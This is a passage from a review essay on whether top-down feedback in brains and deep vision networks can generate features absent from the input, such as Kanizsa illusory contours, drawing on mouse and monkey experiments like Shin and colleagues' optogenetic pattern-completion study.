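# Whether top-down feedback in deep vision networks can generate features absent from the input

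## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The Kanizsa square is a drawing of four black discs on a white page, each missing a quarter. The missing quarters face inwards and mark the corners of a square. According to the review *Development of the Visual Analysis of Form and Contour*, people typically see a square in front of four discs rather than four notched shapes. The square's edges cross the gaps between the discs, where the paper is equally white on both sides. Psychologists call this an illusory contour, meaning an edge that people see where the image has no contrast. The effect occurs in medieval art, and the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa revived scientific interest in it with an article in 1976.

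The viewer's visual system supplies the edge, possibly through feedback. Visual systems process an image in stages. In the brain, signals run from early stages to late ones and also back, and engineers have built artificial networks with similar return connections. A late stage that responds to whole squares could therefore signal the stage that responds to edges and activate edge detectors in the gaps. Whether this happens matters to anyone who infers what a brain or network perceives from its activity. If an edge detector can become active without an edge in the image, its activity does not show that the image had one.

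### Stages, connections and layers

A unit is one neuron in a brain or one artificial neuron in a network. Its activation is its response to an input, which is firing in a biological neuron and a number in an artificial one. Its receptive field is the part of the image where a stimulus alone can make the unit respond. A stimulus outside the receptive field can only raise or lower a response that is already under way.

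Feedforward connections carry signals from the input towards later stages. Lateral connections link units within a stage, and feedback (or top-down) connections run from later stages to earlier ones. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) calls a network recurrent if it has lateral or feedback connections. Feedback here means signals that travel back while the network is processing an input. This excludes ordinary backpropagation, the usual training method, which sends error signals backwards to adjust connection strengths (weights) and does not change the activations.

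Most artificial networks have no feedback in this sense (Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*), but brains have a great deal of it. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about two thirds of all possible pairwise connections between the primate brain's visual areas exist, usually in both directions.

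Signals from the eye pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1, and from there to V2. Neurons in these areas respond to small patches of the scene, and many in V1 respond to edges of one orientation. The retina gets no feedback from the thalamic relay, so for a primate "the input" can mean what leaves the eye. The relay and the cortex receive feedback, so any feature that feedback adds has to appear there.

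Researchers can tell the direction of a connection between cortical areas by which of the cortex's six layers it ends in. Layer 4 of V1 receives most of the input from the eye. The anatomists Felleman and Van Essen surveyed 156 pathways between cortical areas and set out rules to classify them. The review *Predictions not commands* reports that forward projections end mainly in layer 4, while backward projections end in layers 1 and 6 and avoid layer 4. The projection from V2 back to V1 fits this pattern. *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns* describes feedback endings as broad ribbons in layer 1 and the layers just beneath it.

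A response outside layer 4 therefore suggests feedback but does not establish it. Lateral connections also end in the superficial layers, according to *Laminar functional magnetic resonance imaging in vision research*, a review of brain imaging that resolves single layers. The rule also has exceptions. In mice, *Distinct organization of two cortico-cortical feedback pathways* traced feedback from the neighbouring area LM into every layer of V1, with sparse endings in layer 4.

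### What "absent from the input" can mean

The edge of the Kanizsa square is absent from the gap between two discs, but it is not obviously absent from the drawing as a whole, because the notches line up as they would if a white square lay on top of four discs. A feature like this is locally absent, meaning that it is missing from a given unit's receptive field but the rest of the image suggests it. Hidden parts of objects are also locally absent. When a post stands in front of a horse, the viewer perceives the horse's back as continuing behind the post, which psychologists call amodal completion. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* classes an illusory contour as modal completion, since the viewer sees the edge as if it were in plain view. Peters and colleagues cite recordings in which neurons in monkey V1 carried activity for the hidden part of a shape.

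Other features are absent from the whole image. Peters and colleagues give the example of a person who stands at a mirror and imagines a new hairstyle on the reflected face. The image contains the face, but nothing in it suggests the hairstyle, which the person supplies. Training, a cue or an instruction can also supply a missing feature. If a tone has always preceded a tilted grating, and an animal or person responds to the tilt when the tone sounds but the screen stays grey, the response comes from the tone and what they learned about it.

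Sometimes there is no input at all. People have mental images with their eyes shut, and they dream. Neurons in the visual cortex also keep firing in complete darkness, and the structure of this spontaneous activity resembles that of the activity images evoke.

Experiments on one grade of absence are weak evidence about another. A system that completes a locally absent edge infers it from other parts of the image, and the inference is very often correct because real objects do continue behind whatever blocks them. Producing a feature that nothing in the image supports is much closer to invention.

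Some cases fall between the grades. A Mooney image is a photograph reduced to black and white patches until hardly anyone can recognise it. Koenig and He's *Beyond the Feedforward Model* describes how seeing the original photograph once makes the patches easy to recognise for months or even for life. The patches constrain the answer, but viewers also need information from that earlier exposure to reach it.

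### Three questions that one experiment rarely settles

The claim that a network "sees" the Kanizsa square could mean that the square is represented in its activations. A researcher can check this by testing whether edge-responsive units with the right position and orientation are active in the gap. A general rise in activity would not be enough, because extra contrast or arousal could also cause it.

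Whether feedback produced the content is a separate question, which has to be tested by weakening or cutting the feedback and seeing whether the response goes away. Lateral connections or a feedforward stage that combines the right inputs can produce the same response. Peters and colleagues note, for example, that a recurrent network trained only to recognise objects might learn lateral links between edge detectors that fill in a missing piece between two collinear lines.

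Another question is whether anyone perceives the content. Researchers can ask people what they see, or test them on a task that the illusory contour would make easier. Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, did both while masking the notched discs. Participants who were unaware of the discs did not perceive the contour. They contrast this result with reports that neurons in anaesthetised animals responded to illusory contours, although the animals were in no state to see anything. The two findings may conflict, or both may be correct, in which case neurons may signal a contour that nobody perceives.

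### What feedback can add, and what it cannot

Part of the answer follows from principle, without any experiment. In a network with no randomness, the activations at any moment depend on just three things:

activations = F(image, weights, starting state)

Here F stands for the processing, including every round of feedback. If two different scenes produce exactly the same image, and the weights and starting state are also the same, then the activations must be the same and no feedback can distinguish the scenes. The data-processing inequality from information theory generalizes this. If the activations depend on the scene only through the image, they cannot carry more information about the scene than the image does. This holds even if there is random noise inside the network, as long as the noise is independent of the scene.

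So feedback adds no new information about the scene to the network as a whole, though it can bring information to a unit that lacked it. A V1 unit whose receptive field lies in the gap between the discs gets no information about them through its feedforward connections, but it can receive that information through feedback from a unit with a larger receptive field.

Feedback can also add learned content, which is distinct from information about the present scene. Suppose a unit fires for every scene whose surroundings make an edge four times as likely as no edge. Four out of five of these scenes have the edge, but because the unit fires for all of them, an observer can't use its activity to tell which ones do. The content comes from the weights, and whether it is right depends on whether the scene resembles the ones that shaped those weights.

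The starting state needs separate treatment because it can hold true information about the scene that the current image lacks. In an example from van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, someone who has just rung the doorbell at their mother's house expects to see her open the door. That expectation is good evidence about who is behind the door, but it came from earlier inputs, and feedback only delivered it to the visual system. Similarly, the patches in the Mooney image are identical before and after the viewer sees the photograph, so any difference in the response must come from a change in the weights or the starting state.

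Learned content does not, in principle, have to travel by feedback. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte show why by adding lateral and feedback connections to a small three-stage network and running it for three time steps. They then draw a copy of every stage for each step and lay the copies out in a row. A feedback connection from stage two to stage one becomes a connection from stage two at one step to stage one at the next, so it points forwards, like every other connection in the new diagram. The result is a deep feedforward network that computes the same thing as the recurrent one. Any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be "unrolled" this way, so some feedforward network could fill in whatever the recurrent one does.

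Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte still see a role for feedback. An unrolled network may be far too large to fit in a skull or on a chip, while the equivalent recurrent network reuses the same connections at every step. If the input stream has no fixed end, the feedforward version would have to be infinitely deep. They also distinguish two kinds of prior, which is what a system has learned to expect before it weighs the present input. Regularities that never change, such as how common each edge orientation is, may be stored within the visual cortex itself. An expectation about this particular doorstep probably needs a flexible representation elsewhere in the brain, in which case only feedback can carry it into vision.

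The Kanizsa illusion alone does not show that feedback is at work. Koenig and He write that a straightforward bottom-up flow of information cannot explain such figures, which is too strong as a claim about what feedforward computation can do. *Extraction of Surface-Related Features in a Recurrent Model of V1-V2 Interactions* (Weidenbacher and Neumann, 2009) describes a model in which each V2 unit has two elongated subfields that lie end to end. The model multiplies the inputs from the two subfields, so the unit responds only if both receive input. Two line fragments on either side of an empty gap activate it, but a single line end does not. The illusory contour therefore appears in the model's V2 during the feedforward pass. Koenig and He may well be right about human brains, but the support has to come from the timing of responses and from interventions, and they do cite such studies.

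### Driving and modulatory feedback

The same model contains feedback, from V2 to V1, and this feedback cannot create an edge. The reason is arithmetic. Write f for a unit's feedforward input and b for the feedback it receives. In Weidenbacher and Neumann's model the feedback multiplies:

response = f × (1 + b)

With f = 0.2 and b = 0.5 the response rises from 0.2 to 0.3. With f = 0 it stays at 0, however large b becomes. This is modulatory feedback, which only scales a response that is already there. Driving feedback can activate a unit that has no feedforward input, and the simplest form of it is additive:

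response = f + b

Now f = 0 and b = 0.5 give a response of 0.5, so the unit signals a feature that is missing from its receptive field. Weidenbacher and Neumann chose multiplication because feedback that can generate activity on its own might make the loop run out of control. Their model produces an illusory contour in V2, but the V1 units that receive the feedback do not respond at that location.

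The distinction is less clear in a brain than in theory, because neurons usually show some spontaneous firing, even in the dark. Feedback that only multiplies activity could still amplify this background firing in some neurons and not in others, and the resulting pattern might look like a faint edge. This can't happen in artificial units whose activation is exactly zero, because multiplying zero gives zero.

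Some physiological evidence fits the modulatory description. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018), in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, used light to reduce feedback from V2 to V1. The receptive fields of V1 neurons grew, and the neurons responded more weakly to stimuli inside those fields.

Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2026), in *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses*, compared feedforward and feedback pathways between V1 and a higher visual area called PM in mice watching moving gratings. They plotted each neuron's responses to the different directions of motion when the incoming pathway was very active against its responses when the pathway was quiet, and fitted a straight line. A slope above 1 means the pathway multiplies the response, and a positive offset means it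 adds a constant. The average slope was 1.52 among V1 neurons that feedback excited. Among PM neurons that feedforward signals excited, it was 0.90, with an offset more than twice as large as the offset for feedback. When the researchers activated the pathways with light, the slopes were 1.38 for feedback and 0.94 for feedforward, so the difference does not just reflect a common influence on both areas.

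However, both pathways produced both effects in many neurons, and Vasile and colleagues describe a graded bias rather than a strict division. They suggest that feedback excites neurons to refine what is already represented "rather than to introduce new information". Their slopes and offsets describe neurons that had a grating to respond to, and refinement is useful in that situation. A neuron with nothing in its receptive field is a harder test of whether feedback can drive responses. For that case, they cite earlier work with partly hidden images and illusory contours, in which feedback does seem to do so.

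### When a prior should win

If feedback can carry a prior to a unit with an empty receptive field, Bayes' rule determines when that prior should prevail. The rule combines the prior with the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation under each hypothesis.

Take the patch of paper between two notched discs, and suppose that the surroundings favour an edge there by 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. The local sensor reads blank. Suppose also that the light is poor and the sensor often misses edges: it reads blank with probability 0.5 when an edge is present and 0.9 when there is none. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.) Then

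P(edge given blank) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.58 ≈ 0.69

The sensor detected nothing, and an edge is still the better bet. Now replace the sensor with a reliable one, which reads blank with probability 0.05 when an edge is present and 0.95 when there is none:

P(edge given blank) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

The prior still favors an edge by 4 to 1, but a blank from this sensor is strong enough evidence that the edge should be removed. A blank outweighs the prior only if it is more than four times as probable without an edge as with one. That ratio is 1.8 for the poor sensor and 19 for the good one.

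The Kanizsa square remains visible in good light, with a sharp print and healthy eyes, probably because "edge" can mean either a change in brightness, which the sensor detects, or a boundary between surfaces, which the viewer wants to find. The border of a white card on white paper may produce no change in brightness, so even an excellent sensor will read blank there almost as often as it would without a card. If it reads blank with probability 0.90 when the card is there and 0.95 when it isn't, a blank reading lowers the probability of an edge only from 0.80 to 0.79. A viewer can therefore register the blank paper correctly and still see the square.

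The calculation doesn't involve feedback, and its result is a probability, not an activation or an experience. The rule only defines what a good answer would be, so a feedforward network could learn to output 0.69 and 0.17 in the right cases.

### Two conceptions of vision

Vision scientists disagree about whether the brain carries out anything like this calculation. Peters and colleagues wrote their paper to bring the two camps together, and about half of them come from each. Both camps accept that the visual system starts from an observation, the image on the retina, and estimates hidden facts about the world, such as what an object is and how far away it is, but they disagree about how it does this.

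On the discriminative conception, the brain learns a direct mapping from images to the facts that matter for behaviour. It does not work out how common each state of the world is, or what an image of it would look like. The standard example is a deep feedforward network that maps a photograph to a category. Any information such a system has about the world is implicit in the mapping.

On the generative conception, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, the brain has a generative model, which can produce likely images, or likely lower-level activations, from a higher-level description. Given "white square in front of four discs", it can produce notches and edges in the appropriate places. In seeing, the brain runs this model in reverse, looking for the description that best accounts for the image, given a prior over descriptions. Top-down predictions often play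 a part in this search. The best-known version is predictive coding, in which each stage predicts the activity of the stage below and the prediction errors correct both stages.

The speed of human vision counts in favour of the discriminative side. People can pick up the gist of an image they see for 50 milliseconds or less before another image masks it, and masking is thought to disrupt feedback. Knowledge also has little effect on what people see. An observer who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion and knows they are equal still sees one as longer.

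Defenders of the generative view have replies to both points. The experiments on fast recognition used clear, high-contrast pictures. With such pictures the likelihood far outweighs the prior, as it did with the reliable sensor above, so the two conceptions predict much the same behaviour. As for illusions, the visual system may have its own model of the world, which the observer's verbal knowledge does not affect.

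Cases in which the image is poor or unusual support the generative view. People recognise objects under a draped cloth, although no part of the object's surface is visible, and they see solid shapes in Mooney images. A discriminative theorist can answer that a rich enough set of learned features may also handle these cases.

The generative and discriminative accounts also differ on how the brain completes an object partly hidden behind an obstacle. On a generative account, higher areas infer the whole object and send what they infer about its hidden part down to V1 neurons whose visual input comes only from the obstacle. On a discriminative account, lateral connections continue the visible line. The generative account has some trouble explaining why people sometimes complete a shape by simple continuation or symmetry even when they know that the actual object looks different. Peters and colleagues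 suggest that the brain may shield some low-level inferences from high-level ones.

Peters and colleagues warn against equating "generative" with feedback and "discriminative" with feedforward. A discriminative network can be recurrent, and a feedforward network can in principle approximate inference under a generative model arbitrarily closely. Feedback can also do things other than predict the image, such as direct attention or carry signals for learning. Evidence that feedback exists, or even that it fills in an edge, therefore doesn't settle whether a system is generative or discriminative.

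The authors expect some hybrid. In one version, a fast feedforward pass makes a first guess, and slower rounds of prediction and correction improve it when the image is unclear and there is time. Even the existence of a generative model in the visual system is not fully settled. In the abstracts for the 2023 Vision Sciences Society symposium *How does the brain combine generative models and direct discriminative computations*, Doris Tsao, one of the thirteen authors, wrote that experimental evidence for such a model "remains lacking". In the same abstracts, Thomas Naselaris, another of the authors, called the human visual system "obviously generative" because most people can form mental images, but he doubted whether this ability helps anyone to see.

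## Recordings and stimulation of neurons in animals

To find out whether a neuron responds to an edge that the image lacks, researchers first map the neuron's receptive field. They then place an illusory figure so that its illusory contour crosses the receptive field while the notched discs stay outside it. If the neuron fires, it is responding to an edge where the screen is blank.

In 1984, Rüdiger von der Heydt, Esther Peterhans and Günter Baumgartner reported that V2 neurons in awake monkeys responded to illusory contours as if they were real lines or edges. Changes to the figure that made the contour look weaker to people also weakened the response. The team found no such responses in V1, but other groups later did. For example, Sheth, Sharma and colleagues found neurons in both V1 and V2 of cats that responded to illusory edges, with a larger share responding robustly in V2 (*Orientation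 maps of subjective contours in visual cortex*, 1996).

Weidenbacher and Neumann's model shows that the V2 responses do not require feedback. Responses in V1 are harder to explain without it, because V1 neurons have small receptive fields and the signal for a contour has to come from outside them.

Lee and Nguyen (2001), in *Dynamics of subjective contour formation in the early visual cortex*, recorded from V1 and V2 in two awake monkeys viewing Kanizsa squares. V1 neurons responded to the illusory contour, but more weakly and later than V2 neurons. After the figure appeared, the response began at about 70 milliseconds in the superficial layers of V2 and about 95 milliseconds in its deep layers. In V1, it began at about 100 milliseconds in the superficial layers and between 120 and 190 milliseconds in the deep layers.

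V1 responded to the contour some 30 milliseconds after V2, which is enough time for a signal to travel back. If V1 had worked out the contour and passed it forward, it should have responded first. Within V1, the response also appeared first in the superficial layers, where much of the feedback from V2 ends. *Amodal completion instead of predictive coding can explain activity suppression*, a human imaging paper, likewise takes V2's earlier response as a sign that V1 may get the contour from V2.

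V1's lag behind V2 suggests feedback, but it has two other possible explanations. A weak signal takes longer than a strong one to rise above the noise, so part of the lag could come from the measurement. Lateral connections within V1 are also slow, so V1 could complete the contour through them, without feedback, and still finish after V2. A better test is to switch off the higher area and see how V1's responses change.

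### Silencing a higher area in mice

Researchers have used optogenetics to control chosen neurons in mice. They give the neurons a light-sensitive protein, then use light to make them fire. If the neurons are inhibitory, this silences the area around them. The usual target is the lateromedial area (LM), which is next to the primary visual cortex (V1).

*Top-Down Feedback Controls the Cortical Representation of Illusory Contours* (Pak, Ryu et al., 2020) showed that mice can learn to discriminate illusory contours. Neurons in V1 responded to these contours later than to real ones, and their responses depended on the contour's orientation. Inhibiting LM reduced the responses to illusory contours.

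*Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex* (Saeedi et al., 2024) compared V1's responses to real gratings with its responses to gratings that exist only as a brightness illusion. In six mice, silencing LM and a neighbouring area, LI, reduced V1's responses to the illusory gratings but not to the real ones. A general loss of V1 activity would have reduced both.

Silencing LM shows that feedback contributes to the illusory response, but not whether it drives the response or only amplifies it. Suppose lateral connections alone give a V1 neuron in the gap a response of 0.2, and feedback multiplies this by 1.5 to make 0.3. Silencing LM would then lower the response from 0.3 to 0.2, the same drop as if feedback had been adding 0.1. The response to real gratings did not change, which rules out feedback that multiplies all V1 responses by the same factor, but not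 a more selective kind of amplification.

Silencing a whole area is also imprecise, because it removes that area's influence on every other region, including those that send their own feedback to V1. Debes and Dragoi used a more precise method in monkeys in *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation*. They inactivated only the axon endings in V1 that come from V4, a later visual area, and left V1's feedforward and local inputs intact. V1 neurons then responded with lower gain, meaning that the same stimulus produced a smaller response. Like Nurminen and colleagues' experiment on feedback from V2, this is evidence that feedback modulates V1 neurons' responses to a stimulus already in their receptive fields.

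### A grating with a hole in it

Feedback that only multiplies a neuron's other inputs has no effect when those inputs are absent. To test whether feedback can do more, one group of researchers filled a screen with a grating and covered each mouse V1 neuron's receptive field with a grey disc. Many neurons in layers 2 and 3 still fired. Across 1,190 of them, the median peak response was 0.30 with the disc in place and 0.25 for an ordinary patch of grating inside the receptive field, measured as the relative change in brightness of a fluorescent protein that indicates activity. In *Restructuring cortical feedback circuits*, a World Wide seminar abstract on this work, the speaker argues that feedback drives these neurons about as strongly as their normal input does.

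In layer 4, by contrast, the median response of 35 neurons was 2.2 for the ordinary patch and only 0.41 for the covered one. One would expect this pattern from feedback, which mostly avoids layer 4. Responses to the covered grating also came later than ordinary ones, and both anaesthesia and silencing the higher visual areas reduced them more. Silencing LM had the largest selective effect. The responses persisted when the researchers blurred the edge of the disc to check whether the neurons were responding to its sharp border.

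*Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* (Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) found an arrangement of connections that could produce such responses. The researchers stimulated neurons in LM and measured the effect in V1. Feedback was relatively suppressive when the LM and V1 neurons represented the same part of the scene, and relatively facilitating when they represented different parts. An LM neuron that responds to one of the Kanizsa discs could therefore raise the activity of a V1 neuron whose receptive field lies in the gap.

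This is good evidence that feedback can drive V1 neurons in mice, but it is less clear what the neurons signal when it does. When the researchers removed the disc and let the grating cover everything, the neurons responded less, which is odd if they fill in missing stripes. They may instead signal a mismatch between the grey patch and its surroundings, as a prediction error in predictive coding would. *Stimulus-specificity of surround-induced responses in primary visual cortex* (Cuevas et al.) addresses this by varying the stimuli to see how far the response depends on what surrounds the patch. One of the paper's reviewers notes that experiments in monkeys and cats have generally found only modulation from outside the receptive field, so the strong drive may not carry over to primates.

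An illusory contour is more useful for studying content because it has an orientation. A neuron that represents the contour should respond to the same orientation whether the edge is real or illusory, and it should not respond to the notches alone.

### Neurons that respond to the whole figure

Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, designed their experiment to meet this requirement. In awake mice, they used thin probes with many electrodes to record the spikes of neurons in six visual areas at once, and microscopes to film the activity of thousands of neurons containing a fluorescent protein.

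The first test was the traditional one, which uses neurons whose receptive fields are confined to the gap. Only 18 of 1,804 neurons in the V1 probe recordings and 310 of 18,576 in the imaging of V1's layers 2 and 3 qualified. Two thirds of the 18 and about a fifth of the 310 responded to the figure with the illusory bar. Among neurons that responded to real bars, 79% of those recorded with probes and 55% of those imaged preferred the same orientation for real and illusory bars.

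The second test doesn't depend on receptive fields. The mice saw four white discs, each with a black notch that looked like the end of a bar. Each notch pointed either towards the centre of the screen or away from it. If two diagonally opposite notches pointed towards the centre, they formed the ends of an illusory black bar. Shin and colleagues made two such images, one for each diagonal. They made two control images by swapping the bottom halves of the first two.

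| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Illusory bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar image 1 | inwards | outwards | outwards | inwards | yes |
| Bar image 2 | outwards | inwards | inwards | outwards | yes |
| Control 1 | outwards | inwards | outwards | inwards | no |
| Control 2 | inwards | outwards | inwards | outwards | no |

Every notch in a bar image also appears, in the same place and orientation, in one of the controls. For example, a neuron that responds to the inward notch at the bottom right should respond to both bar image 1 and control 1. If a neuron responds to a bar image but to neither control, it must be sensitive to the combination of notches.

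About 4.3% of neurons in layers 2 and 3 of V1 met this condition. Shin and colleagues call them IC-encoders (IC for illusory contour). With thousands of neurons and a significance threshold of 0.05, some would pass by chance, but these neurons also behaved as expected with different stimuli. When the mice saw single real lines, the IC-encoders preferred the orientation of their illusory bar. Many of them had receptive fields outside the gap, so they are a broader class than the neurons in the monkey experiments.

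Shin and colleagues also wanted to know whether V1 as a whole represents the illusory bar in the way it represents a real one. They trained a decoder to tell from V1 activity which of the four images a mouse was looking at. They then showed the mouse a probe image with real edges, which the decoder had never met. The probe had as many pixels in common with a bar image as with one of the controls, so a decoder that tracked only the shared pixels should choose the two equally often. Instead, it chose the matching bar image with a probability of 0.51 and the control with a probability of 0.22. (The other two images account for the remaining 0.27, and chance is 0.25 for each.)

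Even with pixel similarity equalised, the probe might resemble the bar image more closely in some other low-level way that V1 neurons respond to. If so, the bias should also appear in layer 4, V1's main input layer, and it didn't. This comparison is useful but not conclusive, because the layer 4 result comes from eight recording sessions in only two mice. The reverse test gave a consistent result, with a decoder trained on images of real bars recognising the illusory bar of the same orientation. The bias in layers 2 and 3 also remained when the researchers swapped black and white.

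The small group of IC-encoders accounted for almost all of this effect. When the researchers set the IC-encoders' activity to zero in the decoder's input, the bias towards the bar image disappeared. A decoder that used only IC-encoders, about 30 neurons per session, still showed the bias. The researchers also identified "segment responders", neurons that respond to an inward notch at one of the four discs. A decoder trained on about 69 of these could tell the four images apart but showed no significant bias.

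### Activating the cells without an image

These recordings show that the content is present in V1, but not how the IC-encoders affect the rest of V1. To find out, Shin and colleagues activated these neurons directly in four mice.

Each mouse's V1 neurons carried two proteins, one that glows more brightly when the neuron is active and one that makes the neuron fire when a laser hits it. The mouse first looked at the images while a microscope recorded about 2,000 neurons. While the mouse was still in place, a computer searched the recording for IC-encoders and segment responders. The final stage used no visual stimulus, and GeekWire, a technology news site, describes the screen as blank and grey. A laser split into many small spots hit a chosen group of about 20 neurons with ten pulses over about a second. Two groups consisted of IC-encoders, one for each of the two bars, and two consisted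 of segment responders, one for the notches that form each bar.

The key measurement is of the neurons the laser did not target. The researchers excluded every neuron within 50 micrometres of a target, since stray light might have activated it. They trained a decoder on the remaining neurons' responses to the four images, then applied it to those neurons' activity during the laser stimulation. If activating the IC-encoders for bar 1 had no organised effect on these neurons, the decoder would choose bar image 1 about a quarter of the time.

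The decoder selected the matching image at a median rate of 0.37 across 32 groups of IC-encoders. For 37 groups of segment responders, the median was 0.23, which is no better than chance. The decoder was not very accurate with real images either, averaging 0.48, compared with 0.40 on the laser trials. Stimulating a few cells with nothing on the screen therefore brought the decoder about two thirds of the way from chance to its accuracy with real images.

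This effect, in which part of a pattern of activity brings back the rest, is called pattern completion. Shin and colleagues also stimulated neurons that responded to one of the control images but to neither bar image. The researchers matched these neurons to the IC-encoders in number and selectivity, but they were much less effective at recreating the activity for their own image, so the effect was not a general property of cells that prefer one picture.

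An earlier experiment from the same laboratory showed that lateral connections in V1 can suppress neurons as well as excite them. In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024) stimulated groups of ten V1 neurons with no visual stimulus present. Cells within 30 micrometres of a target became more active on average, and cells further away became less active. The stimulation significantly activated 2.3% of the other neurons and suppressed 5.6%. Shin and colleagues also saw widespread suppression, but when they stimulated IC-encoders, it followed a brief, selective rise in the activity of neurons that respond to the bar image. In the recreated pattern, some neurons probably become more active and others less active.

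This pattern arose with no image present, so V1 can hold activity that resembles its response to an illusory bar even when the bar is absent from the whole input. However, the laser supplied the starting signal, not feedback. The experiment suggests that if feedback reached the same few cells during normal vision, local connections would spread its effect well beyond them.

### Eye movements, receptive fields and lateral connections

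Eye movements could undermine the inference that the illusory response in V1 comes from feedback, because a small movement could bring a notch into a receptive field that the researchers believed was empty. A reviewer raised a similar objection to Cuevas et al., who responded in their published reply. Shin and colleagues kept only the trials in which the eye stayed within 8 degrees of its usual position, and the results held. That margin is rather generous, since the gap between diagonal discs was just 16 degrees wide. The control images are better evidence against this explanation. An eye movement that exposes an IC-encoder to a notch should also make it respond to the control image with the same notch, unless the mouse moves its eyes differently for each image, and the researchers found no such bias.

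A badly mapped receptive field could have the same effect as an eye movement. To guard against this, Shin and colleagues repeated the traditional test with wider gaps and finer maps. For IC-encoders, the control images again rule out an unnoticed response to a single notch. They can't rule out a neuron that gets a weak feedforward signal from each of two notches. The two signals together might make it fire, but neither would alone, so neither would appear on a receptive field map.

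Shin and colleagues argue against this by noting that IC-encoders did not have larger receptive fields than other neurons. But signals too weak to cause firing would not enlarge a measured receptive field. Shin and colleagues also state that when a neuron's receptive field lies wholly in the gap, its responses to the illusory bar are "by definition, not bottom up". This claim needs evidence, not just a definition. The lack of a signal in layer 4, the delay that Pak and colleagues measured, and the effect of silencing LM support it better.

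Lateral connections are the hardest alternative to exclude, and the laser experiment indicates that they play an important role. They might also start the process, if neurons that respond to the notches activate the IC-encoders directly. Activating segment responders with the laser did not recreate the pattern, which counts against this. However, the laser activated only about 16 of them at a time, which may not have been enough. A real image drives many more neurons and also sends input through the thalamus.

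A further experiment tested where each kind of cell sends its signals. Shin and colleagues stimulated V1 neurons in two mice while imaging the higher areas. If segment responders carry signals about the notches to the higher areas, stimulating them should produce the bar pattern there. The paper reports that stimulating segment responders did this and stimulating IC-encoders did not. It describes the difference as stark, but the median rate was 0.278 for segment responders and 0.275 for IC-encoders, with chance again at 0.25. The first result was just significant (p = 0.046, one-tailed) and came from 22 groups, and the second came from 11. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of cell have different roles. The completion in V1 could therefore have involved a loop through higher areas, although local connections are the simpler explanation.

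The paper's own evidence for feedback to the IC-encoders comes from spike timing. If a V1 neuron tends to fire within 1 to 10 milliseconds of a neuron in a higher area, more often than slow shared fluctuations would explain, the higher neuron may be exciting it. By this measure, the 79 IC-encoders in the probe recordings received more excitatory connections from higher areas than the 526 segment responders did. This evidence is correlational, since a third neuron that excites both could produce the same timing. Shin and colleagues rely on the earlier silencing experiments for causal evidence.

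They nevertheless call their results "definitive biological evidence" that loops between areas are essential for illusory contours, as work on artificial networks had predicted. That claim is too strong, because the evidence for feedback and the evidence for local completion come from different experiments on different sets of neurons. Their explanation is still the most likely one: higher areas infer the bar, feedback activates the IC-encoders, and lateral connections spread the pattern through V1. But it fits poorly with the finding that no higher area in these mice represented the bar substantially better than V1 did, whereas in the monkeys the illusory signal was stronger in V2 than in V1.

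In a single experiment, researchers could silence LM while a mouse looks at the illusory bar and check whether the IC-encoders stop responding, then silence it again while a laser activates those cells. If feedback starts the process and V1 completes it, silencing LM should abolish the response to the picture but not the response to the laser.

These results do not show that the mouse saw a bar when the laser came on. Hillel Adesnik, the study's senior author, told GeekWire that the team had generated a "controlled hallucination" in the neurons downstream of the IC-encoders, but added that "we can't say that it actually made it to the highest levels of perception". He said researchers would have to train a mouse before they could find out what it experiences. This looks feasible, because mice that learn to discriminate the orientation of real edges can transfer the skill to illusory contours,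 and vice versa. Researchers could train a mouse to report the orientation of a real bar, then activate its IC-encoders while it views a blank screen and see which orientation it reports.

### Degraded faces in macaques

Almost all the causal evidence on illusory features comes from mice. *The Brain's Second Look* (Shi, 2026), a Caltech doctoral thesis, adds monkey recordings from much later in the visual system. Shi recorded simultaneously from ML and AM, two face patches (regions where most neurons respond to faces). ML comes earlier in the pathway than AM.

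The thesis defends the generative view, for which Shi's supervisor, Doris Tsao, had found experimental evidence lacking in 2023. If the monkeys recognised degraded faces by top-down prediction, AM might identify the face first and then send that information back to ML. Shi therefore measured when each patch's response to a degraded face came to match its response to the intact one. Across a wide range of degradations, this happened in ML before AM, as expected in a feedforward system. Degrading the image was not enough to reveal any top-down influence, at least in monkeys that viewed the faces without a task.

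After the monkeys had learned to associate Mooney faces with the original photographs, ML's responses to different upright Mooney faces became easier to tell apart and generalised better between the Mooney and intact versions. Shi suggests that top-down signals may contribute only when the animal has learned something that can resolve the image. The learning effect fits the generative view better than the timing result does, but it concerns faces in ML rather than edges in V1. Learning may also have changed the connections within ML or leading into it, in which case the new responses would not require feedback.

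## Brain imaging of people who see, expect or imagine

People can say what they see, whereas a mouse must be trained to report it. But the measurements in people are coarser, because researchers can rarely put electrodes into a healthy person's visual cortex. Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. When a patch of brain becomes more active, fresh blood flows in over the next few seconds. The scanner produces one number for each voxel, a block of tissue usually two or three millimetres across.

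On its own, fMRI is far too slow to show the order of events in the cortex, so it can't detect a lag like the one Lee and Nguyen measured between V2 and V1 in monkeys.

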